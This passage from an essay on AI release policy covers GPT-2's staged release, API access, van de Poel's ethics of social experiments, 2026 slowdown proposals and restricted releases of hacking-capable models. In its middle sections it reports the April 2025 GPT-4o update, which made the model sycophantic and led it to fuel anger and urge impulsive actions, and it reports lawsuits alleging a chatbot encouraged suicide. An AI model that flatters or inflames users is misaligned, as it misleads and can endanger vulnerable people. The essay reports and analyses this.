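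Solaiman and colleagues collected the results in the report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which OpenAI published in August 2019 and updated in November. The credibility scores in the table come from the Cornell partners' survey, which OpenAI cited when it released the full model.

| 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 | What OpenAI did at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
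| February | 124 million | not given | Withheld the larger versions and the training data |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Published sample texts from all four sizes and began sharing larger versions with partners |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | Published the first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The small gain in credibility from the third version to the fourth made OpenAI "more inclined" to release the fourth, so a measurement did influence a decision, as a staged rollout requires. But a developer who compares each version only with the one before can approve several small increases that add up to a large one, without ever having approved the total. Here, the last step added 0.19 points, while the last two together added 0.84.

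In another Cornell experiment, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found it could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed what a determined group could do with the model, but not that any group was doing it.

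OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the text from the largest version. The company thought that a detector in everyday use would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time. If a website checked a million posts written by people, a detector that misclassified 5 percent of them would wrongly flag 50,000 posts as machine-written, while one that misclassified 0.1 percent would flag 1,000.

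OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of actual misuse of GPT-2. Its staff had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found nobody doing it. They acknowledged that they could not be aware of all threats. Solaiman and colleagues had looked for misuse in publicly accessible forums, where governments are unlikely to discuss their plans for propaganda.

Most of these findings did not come from deployment. The partners had private access, and the surveys, propaganda experiments and detection tests could all have gone ahead without a public release. The public releases added examples of what people would build, such as a code-completion tool, and a chance to watch for misuse. GPT-2 is therefore better evidence for taking time between releases than for learning from public use. It also somewhat supports the claim about adaptation, at least among specialists. Hugging Face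 and a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back their own largest models, and researchers started work on detection before the strongest version of GPT-2 was out.

### What nine months could not show

Nobody can tell from GPT-2's slow release whether the caution worked, because no comparable model was released all at once to the same public. If GPT-2 did little harm, that may be because OpenAI released it slowly or because it was never dangerous. Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

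The result is also weak evidence about better models. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable and coherent. Spammers who ignored GPT-2 because it made errors such as describing fires burning under water might well want a successor that made fewer of them.

Nine months was too short to measure the wider effects. The Cornell team measured whether people believed particular articles, but not whether readers came to trust newspapers less or publishers hired fewer writers. Few firms used the model, so there was little chance of detecting either effect. Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report, later wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

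OpenAI also had less control over the timetable than the word "staged" suggests. By August its staff had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed the release partly to give the field a full example of the process. Shevlane's dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats staged release as dependent on coordination, because one developer can delay a technology only while the others also wait.

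### From downloads to company-run interfaces

The meaning of "staged release" changed with GPT-3. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and offered access through an API, an interface that let customers' programs send text to the model over the internet and receive text back. OpenAI began with a small private trial, reviewed what each customer planned to build, and limited how much text each could generate. It dropped its waiting list once it felt more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

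The stages became groups of users, as with Dots, instead of increasingly strong models. With an API the company can watch every request, change the rules overnight and cut off a customer, which makes learning from use much more practical than it was in 2019. It isn't foolproof, however. Stability AI tried a similar sequence in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering access through its own service before releasing the model, but the model leaked after 12 days.

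The change also affected who learns from deployment. Anybody could download GPT-2 and study it, but only OpenAI holds the full record of what people ask GPT-3 to do. Shevlane describes the study of how people use GPT-3 as a missed opportunity for academic research. Economists who want to study its effects on clerks or copywriters have to ask the company for data or look for evidence elsewhere.

*Staged release* questions the value of the newer form of the practice. Most new models are only slightly better than those already on sale, so there is little need to smooth the transition. A developer that tests well before release and monitors use well afterwards would gain little more from staging. But the post argues that probably no developer does both well yet, and that staging will probably matter more once a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. It suggests initially withholding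 fine-tuning and the extra software that lets a model carry out long tasks. These arguments are about misuse, not employment, and a model that is only slightly better can still change how many clerks an employer needs.

### The older case for small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper made the general argument for small steps long before AI companies did. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge. He also contrasted reformers who try to remake a whole society according to a plan with the "piecemeal engineer", who adjusts one institution at a time, compares the results with what she expected and keeps looking for unwanted side effects. She avoids reforms so large and complicated that she couldn't tell which change caused which result.

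Popper thought people run such experiments all the time. A grocer who opens a new shop finds out whether the street needs one, and can close it if it doesn't. Someone planning a whole society changes so much at once that he can't trace his mistakes. He also tends to suppress complaints because they get in the way of the plan, and so he loses evidence of what is going wrong.

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion from watching officials at work. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that nobody can compare every possible policy against every goal. Officials instead compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, and Lindblom thought they were right to. They can learn from past steps what similar steps will probably do, so they don't have to make predictions that go beyond anyone's knowledge. With each step, they can check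 what they expected from the last one, and they can often fix an error quickly. He conceded that officials who work this way may miss excellent policies that can't be reached through small changes.

For both men, the method works only if people can see mistakes and correct them. The grocer can do both, because he sees an empty shop within weeks and risks only his own money. OpenAI is in a similar position when a Dot books the wrong flight, because the user complains and engineers fix the fault. The harm is much harder to see and correct when a firm decides not to replace a clerk who has left. No user complains, and the clerk who would have got the job never learns of it. If a college has closed a secretarial course in the meantime, withdrawing the Dot would not reopen it.

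Popper's engineer also has to write down what she expects, or she has nothing to compare the results with. OpenAI's list of possible harms in February 2019 included no rates or dates, so when misuse had not appeared by November, nobody could say how much that differed from what the company had expected. Learning by small steps needs modest forecasts at every step, which is close to Croy's objection to Collingridge. Advocates of simulation could supply some of these forecasts.

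In a 1964 reply to Lindblom, Yehezkel Dror argued that muddling through also requires present policies to be broadly satisfactory, and both the problems and the means of dealing with them to change slowly. OpenAI makes a similar assumption when it expects to learn about each model from the one before it.

### If the next model is very different

Even if AI improves smoothly, its effects may appear suddenly. Suppose an AI agent has to get all ten steps of an office task right. If its errors are independent and it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes about 11 percent of tasks. At 90 percent per step it completes 35 percent, at 95 percent it completes 60 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 90 percent. An employer who wants nine tasks in ten done correctly before leaving the agent unsupervised will keep all their clerks through the first three versions and may need far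 fewer with the fourth. An economist who studied the first three versions would correctly have found no effect on jobs, but that finding would have been useless for predicting the effect of the fourth.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues this point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to the 2025 document. He agrees that releasing models helps for now, with proper precautions, but he thinks OpenAI assumes far too much continuity. He names GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that may already have been sharp breaks, and he expects the most important breaks are still to come. These include the point when AI no longer needs a person to check its work and the point when existing safety methods stop working. He suspects that these methods will fail just as models become more dangerous, because greater capability would cause both.

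A sharp break would weaken OpenAI's three claims by different amounts. Some of what the company knows about misuse would still apply, since people who sell dubious medicines will probably want to advertise them with any model. Adaptation would hold up less well, because readers who learned to spot GPT-2's clumsy repetitions would look for the wrong signs in fluent text and might trust it more than they should. Knowledge of the effects on jobs would become the least reliable, as the example of the employer with the ten-step task shows.

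OpenAI's 2025 document partly concedes this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In 2023 the company wrote that AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a slow transition would probably be fast in its final stages. OpenAI has since contrasted a view of AI as a "normal technology", which leaves society time to adapt, with one in which superintelligence arrives. The case for iterative deployment is much stronger on the first view. These concessions mean that a good record with past models can't establish that the next release is safe. They don't refute the policy, since lessons that carry over imperfectly are still better than none.

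Mowshowitz also objects that anyone who waits for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. If a harm doubles every six months and a government needs two years to pass a law, the harm will be 16 times as large by the time the law passes. Releases can also speed up AI development. In his view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of spending on AI and turned OpenAI into a product company. This left society less time to adapt before the next model. OpenAI's account of deployment as a source of feedback leaves out this effect.

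Mowshowitz concludes that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if developers also use it to decide when to stop. He cites GPT-2 as a case where OpenAI tested its fears while it could still turn the model off. That is true of the versions OpenAI had not yet released, but it could not recall the copies people had downloaded. His argument fits an API better, because the developer can shut off access, and he accepts that developers can move faster when they keep that control.

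### Restricted release

OpenAI allows for stopping, or at least for narrowing access. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment outweighed the benefits. According to the 2025 document, it might then test a model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed while keeping the AI itself inside the company.

OpenAI used some of these options in 2026 with a model called GPT-6 Astra. In August, after internal tests, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities and slowed the model's development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It moved the work into isolated test environments with restricted network access. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected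 systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It gave the strongest of these abilities only to a small group that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, it released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

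OpenAI discovered Astra's most dangerous ability through tests, before customers had used the model. It also held back a newer model just before unveiling Dots because its researchers had concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). So the claim that developers can learn only from deployment is too strong when applied to what a model can do. It is more convincing when applied to what people will do with the model, but stages that last a few days leave little time to find out, whereas OpenAI released GPT-2, a far weaker model, over nine months.

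Restricting access to a model also limits what anyone can learn from deploying it. Security teams at power companies can report how Astra helps them defend a network. To judge a wider release, OpenAI would need to know about the experience of small firms with no security team, and it can infer little about that from the power companies' reports. The more dangerous a model is, the more its developer has to rely on tests, expert judgement and perhaps simulation, the sources that iterative deployment was meant to improve on.

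For hacking, OpenAI at least had a written threshold that triggered the delay. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI also named "social and economic disruptions" among the harms that could make it change course, but it did not specify how large a fall in clerical hiring, for example, would count.

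## The view that the public should not be the test

Even if OpenAI had specified how large a fall in clerical hiring would make it stop, it would learn of the fall only after clerks had lost work. Critics of learning by deployment object that those clerks never agreed to be part of the test. They add that some harm is irreversible or appears late, that competition leaves no time to learn from the harm, and that people may come to depend on a product before anyone knows its effects.

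A subscriber who connects a Dot to her email has at least accepted some terms, unlike a clerk who loses his job because his employer uses Dots. Ibo van de Poel (2015), a philosopher of technology at Delft, discusses this problem in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He cites a European expert group that warned in 2007 of serious ethical issues if citizens routinely become subjects in "experiments which are not called by name".

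Asking each person for consent would not work, as van de Poel explains. Nobody can list all the people a new technology will affect, and requiring everyone's consent would let any one person veto it, however large the benefit to everyone else. Consent also requires information about the risks, and that information may not exist yet for a new technology.

Some harm appears late. Van de Poel notes that engineers have more than fifty years of experience with nuclear power, but very little with storing waste for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, a school can see within a month whether pupils hand in better essays with a chatbot's help, but may need a decade to learn whether those pupils can write without one. Other harm is irreversible as soon as it happens, as when somebody dies or a criminal downloads a dangerous model.

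Competition between developers leaves less time for learning. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Suppose researchers need nine months to measure how a model affects pupils, and companies release a stronger model every three months. When the results come out, the model studied will be three releases behind.

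A product is hard to withdraw once people depend on it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because so many users protested. Those users still had a newer version of the chatbot. A firm that had replaced its clerks with Dots would have a much stronger reason to object if OpenAI withdrew it.

These objections have different remedies. Smaller steps can limit irreversible harm, and an agreement among companies could allow more time for learning, but neither would give the clerk a say. A vote would, although voters can approve a disastrous release.

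### Van de Poel's conditions for a social experiment

Van de Poel does not want to ban experiments on the public. Like Popper and Lindblom, he favours introducing a technology gradually, and he asks under what conditions this is acceptable.

Van de Poel looked for an answer in the rules for medical experiments on people. He sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule under four principles (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice) and added responsibility. He then adapted them to technology, where risks are often collective or unknown. For example, doctors must show that the expected benefits of a trial outweigh its risks. Nobody can calculate that balance for unknown risks, so he requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. He replaces individual consent with requirements that people be informed, that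 a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that its subjects be able to influence it and withdraw.

The table applies his sixteen conditions to the release of Dots, counting clerks as well as subscribers among the subjects.

| Condition | How the release of Dots compares |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits | Doubtful, since trials with volunteer employers could come first |
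| 2. Monitoring, with privacy protected | Possible for subscribers' use, but that use reveals little about clerks |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | OpenAI is able to, but has set no threshold for job losses |
| 4. Containment of risks | Partial, for example when a Dot waits for the user's approval |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Largely met, with three groups of users in three months |
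| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Doubtful once employers reorganise their offices |
| 7. No damage to resilience | Depends on whether firms keep staff who can do the work |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Unclear who must act if clerical hiring falls |
| 10. Subjects are informed | Met for subscribers at best |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | No legislature voted on the release |
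| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Subscribers can send feedback, while clerks have no such channel |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Subscribers can cancel, while clerks cannot |
| 14. Vulnerable subjects are protected or particularly benefit | No special protection for clerks |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Doubtful if subscribers gain and clerks lose |
| 16. Harm is reversible or compensated | A wrong purchase often is, while a lost career may not be |

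Dots do fairly well for subscribers and badly for clerks. Some workers fall in between. They use AI only because their employer chose it, so they can't easily withdraw. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to such settings.

The right to withdraw is the hardest condition to meet. Nobody could withdraw from a labour market that computers had changed, so a strict reading would have ruled out computers too. Van de Poel allows for this by treating the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and says they are "not intended as a checklist". But if bystanders can't leave an experiment, it matters more that somebody answerable to them has approved it. OpenAI could reply that legislatures approve a product by leaving it legal. That is somewhat convincing for a familiar product, but much less so for one that legislators had not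 seen when they wrote the law.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The cause lay partly in OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

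As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the honest answer, but if both signals count equally, the honest answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training favours flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it specifically, and none of the tests required before release measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions,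 a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users did not know to watch for problems.

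In the first account, OpenAI blamed its excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It disclosed the testers' doubts only in the second account, on 2 May. There it said it would add tests for sycophancy, be willing to block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good, and give more weight to testers' judgement. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

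The episode is weak evidence that a full release was necessary, although supporters of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI noticed the fault within three days, reversed it within five and improved its procedures. Before the release, people inside the company had noticed something wrong, and OpenAI could have written a test for sycophancy. It had also tried the model on a small group first, as a staged rollout requires. That trial failed to catch the fault because OpenAI measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger or longer trial with the same measure would probably have given the same wrong result with more confidence.

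OpenAI wrote that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. It learned this from public use, and a test could hardly have revealed it. Sycophancy is far more dangerous for someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than for someone polishing a cover letter. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed. Restoring the old model could not undo decisions that users had already made on the updated model's advice.

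### Chatbots and users in mental distress

OpenAI took much longer to respond to the related risk that a chatbot may make a distressed person worse. It opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and introduced GPT-4o in May 2024. A year later, in its second account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI acknowledged that personal advice had not been a primary focus. Its staff were already studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that research was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

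In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in its court filing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025 plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits over other suicides and over delusions, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early. The complaints cannot establish what caused these deaths and illnesses.

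On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a lonely or distressed person may have. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. In October it published an estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

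These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people who are already unwell use it. Researchers would have to compare similar people with and without the chatbot, or with different versions of it, to find ChatGPT's effect. OpenAI also reported that a newer model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory replies in such conversations, but this is not yet evidence that fewer users come to harm.

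The delay is easier to establish than the harm. OpenAI first published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning nearly three years after releasing ChatGPT and 17 months after introducing GPT-4o. It recognised the sycophancy fault in three days, but nearly everyone who used the April update could see the flattery. By OpenAI's estimate, a trial with 10,000 people would include only about 15 users a week with signs of suicidal planning. Even if the model made things worse for a third of them, that would be five people, and their thumbs-up ratings would not reveal the harm.

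### Proposals to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies proposed ways to slow AI development, mostly out of concern about dangers larger than chatbots that flatter users.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that a company or country under competitive pressure will not slow down alone, and that the means to slow down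 together do not exist.

Amodei went further in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of AI progress. The commentator Michael Parekh explains in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that, under the proposal, government or licensed outside testers could block a model's release and even its training inside the company. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

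Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the wait might get longer. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

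Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop instead of slowing down slightly. For the sake of argument, he supposes that six more generations of models separate a takeoff in self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. The longer delay could give governments time to respond, but 84 days would rarely be enough to pass a law.

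Even the longer wait alone would not keep the public from being the test, because it restricts the use of a model to build its successor, and a company could still sell that model to millions of people on the first day. Outside testers with the power to block releases would come closer to meeting van de Poel's conditions, particularly if they answered to an elected government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Anthropic's voluntary steps don't resolve that objection, because the company can abandon them.

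On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence among the practices they call unlawful. They cite documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI might destroy humanity. An executive's warning is evidence of what the executive believes, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies broke the law.

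The plaintiffs want a freeze, Amodei wants to avoid one, and the signers of the employees' statement want to make a slowdown possible. All of them are mainly concerned about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Their proposals might do little to address worries about clerical jobs or dependence on chatbots.

### The costs of waiting

Opponents of delay reply that it also harms people who never agreed to it. If an AI system could help find a treatment two years sooner, waiting harms the patients who die in those two years. Amodei gives medicine, science and reducing poverty as reasons to continue. Medical ethics usually treats inflicting harm as worse than failing to provide a benefit, which favours the critics. But van de Poel includes doing good among his principles, and a large enough benefit could override some of his conditions. The argument for speed is therefore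 much stronger for a medical tool with a demonstrated benefit than for an agent that finds price refunds.

A pause also teaches people little about a model's effects on society if nobody is using the model. During its six-week delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times. This work was useful, but it could not show how the next model would affect schools or offices. Van de Poel's own argument supports this reply, since he holds that people discover some effects of a technology only by introducing it.

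The reply leaves out the models people already use. If companies stopped releasing stronger ones for a year, hundreds of millions of people would keep using the current ones, and researchers could study effects that take months to appear. They would learn less about future models, especially very different ones. But they might get the time to learn that the critics want, and finish a study of today's chatbots before the companies replaced them.

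### Restricted first access

Restricted access, which OpenAI used for Astra, falls between a pause and a full release. Anthropic did the same in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes how the company gave the model to its launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon to less careful developers, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

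By 22 May, about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Progress in software security was now limited by how fast people could check, disclose and repair flaws, rather than by how fast they could find them. The project revealed this about how institutions cope with AI without a public release, which counts against the view that only wide deployment teaches anything about society.

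In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that outsiders would need to check its results. His first point is serious because the head start was meant for repairing software, and finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until they are fixed.

Anthropic then quickly widened access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it invited about 150 more organisations in early June. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. The repairs were probably far from complete, so the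 safety of the public release depended heavily on the new safeguards.

Anthropic has kept the two levels of access since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but that only vetted organisations can use its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The arrangement largely meets van de Poel's conditions of containment and deliberate scaling up. The partners chose to take part and could leave. The wider public had no vote, although Anthropic worked with the US government before the June expansion.

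Restricted access suits cybersecurity because the people who can reduce the harm are known in advance and can use the model to do it. A bank's security team can repair its software before criminals get a similar tool. A clerk is not protected if his employer is among the first to get an AI agent, and even if the clerk got the agent first, his employer could still cut his job later. A restricted release of office agents would have to protect him in another way, such as through an employer's promise to keep current staff during the trial or to pay for retraining afterwards.

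## The view that preparation need not wait for a forecast

A government could also protect clerks, for example by strengthening unemployment insurance before anyone knows how many will need it. People who favour this approach start from deep uncertainty, where nobody can attach trustworthy probabilities to the outcomes. They look for robust policies, which do tolerably well in many possible futures even if they are seldom the best for any one.

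Suppose a labour ministry can respond to AI agents in offices by doing nothing, retraining every clerk now, or preparing the law, software and training places for a scheme that would start only if clerks began losing their jobs. The table gives invented costs to society, in billions of dollars.

| Response | Little job loss | Moderate job loss | Heavy job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 100 |
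| Retrain everyone now | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| Standby scheme | 2 | 10 | 40 |

A ministry that forecast little job loss would do nothing, and one that forecast heavy job loss would retrain everyone. Without a forecast, the ministry can compare how much more each response might cost than the best response for the same future, which decision theorists call regret. Doing nothing could cost up to $70 billion more, retraining everyone up to $15 billion more, and the standby scheme up to $10 billion more. To fill in the table, the ministry still has to project what each response would cost in each future, but it can choose a response without knowing which future will occur.

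Waiting to see would mean doing nothing until clerks had already lost their jobs. New America's *Complexity and Global AI Governance* warns that this approach faces Collingridge's dilemma.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the best-known version of this view for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people and firms adopt the products, and society reorganises around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not change the economy quickly.

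Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, productivity statistics showed little benefit from it. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Safety also slows adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. In ordinary offices, the obstacle is more often that nobody has written down much of what experienced staff know. An AI company can't train a model on that knowledge, and each employer may have to work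 out for itself how to use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to AI and using it a lot. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

### Adoption in 2026

More recent figures support them on how intensively people use AI, but less clearly on how quickly people adopt it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI at 62 percent in May 2026. Only a quarter of those users, or about 15 percent of everyone surveyed, used it every day.

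Eighteen percent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent. Most adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI. A clerk at a big bank may therefore face AI years before a clerk at a small building firm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but describes the evidence for the whole economy as early and mixed.

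Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues instead that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons mostly count curious early users. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

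Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about firms' use of AI up to early 2026. But slow adoption so far is weak evidence about the next few years, because fast adoption also starts slowly. The comparison with electricity may also fit AI agents less well. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electric motors, whereas an agent can use the same email and websites as the clerk it replaces. The employer still has to learn when to trust the agent, but that may take much less than 40 years. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a draft by a large group of researchers, describes the speed and breadth of AI's adoption as unprecedented, which would make any historical comparison a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

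### What they mean by resilience

The policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend depend less on slow diffusion than their economic predictions do. They reject the usual method of multiplying the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do. A car insurer can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate them from the rules of the game, but AI catastrophes have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Experts' estimates of their probability often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

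They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to limit the damage from a shock and keep functioning. Governments have to build it before the harm occurs, but they don't need to know exactly what the harm will be. A hospital that can restore its records from backups will recover from a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA also makes biological attacks harder in either case.

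Narayanan and Kapoor call several kinds of policy "no regret" because they expect these policies to help in any future. Governments can protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets. They can hire technical experts, fund research on risks and require developers to be transparent. They can set up early-warning systems, make companies report harmful incidents and protect whistleblowers.

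The two researchers also want governments to help people benefit from AI through training, digitised public records and clearer law. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan summarises their advice as "improve resilience, promote diffusion". These aims can conflict, since faster adoption gives displaced clerks less time to adjust. Stronger safety nets, which they also recommend, would have to come first or grow as quickly as adoption.

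They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They expect such restrictions to fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling. A society that relied on the restrictions would be poorly prepared when they failed.

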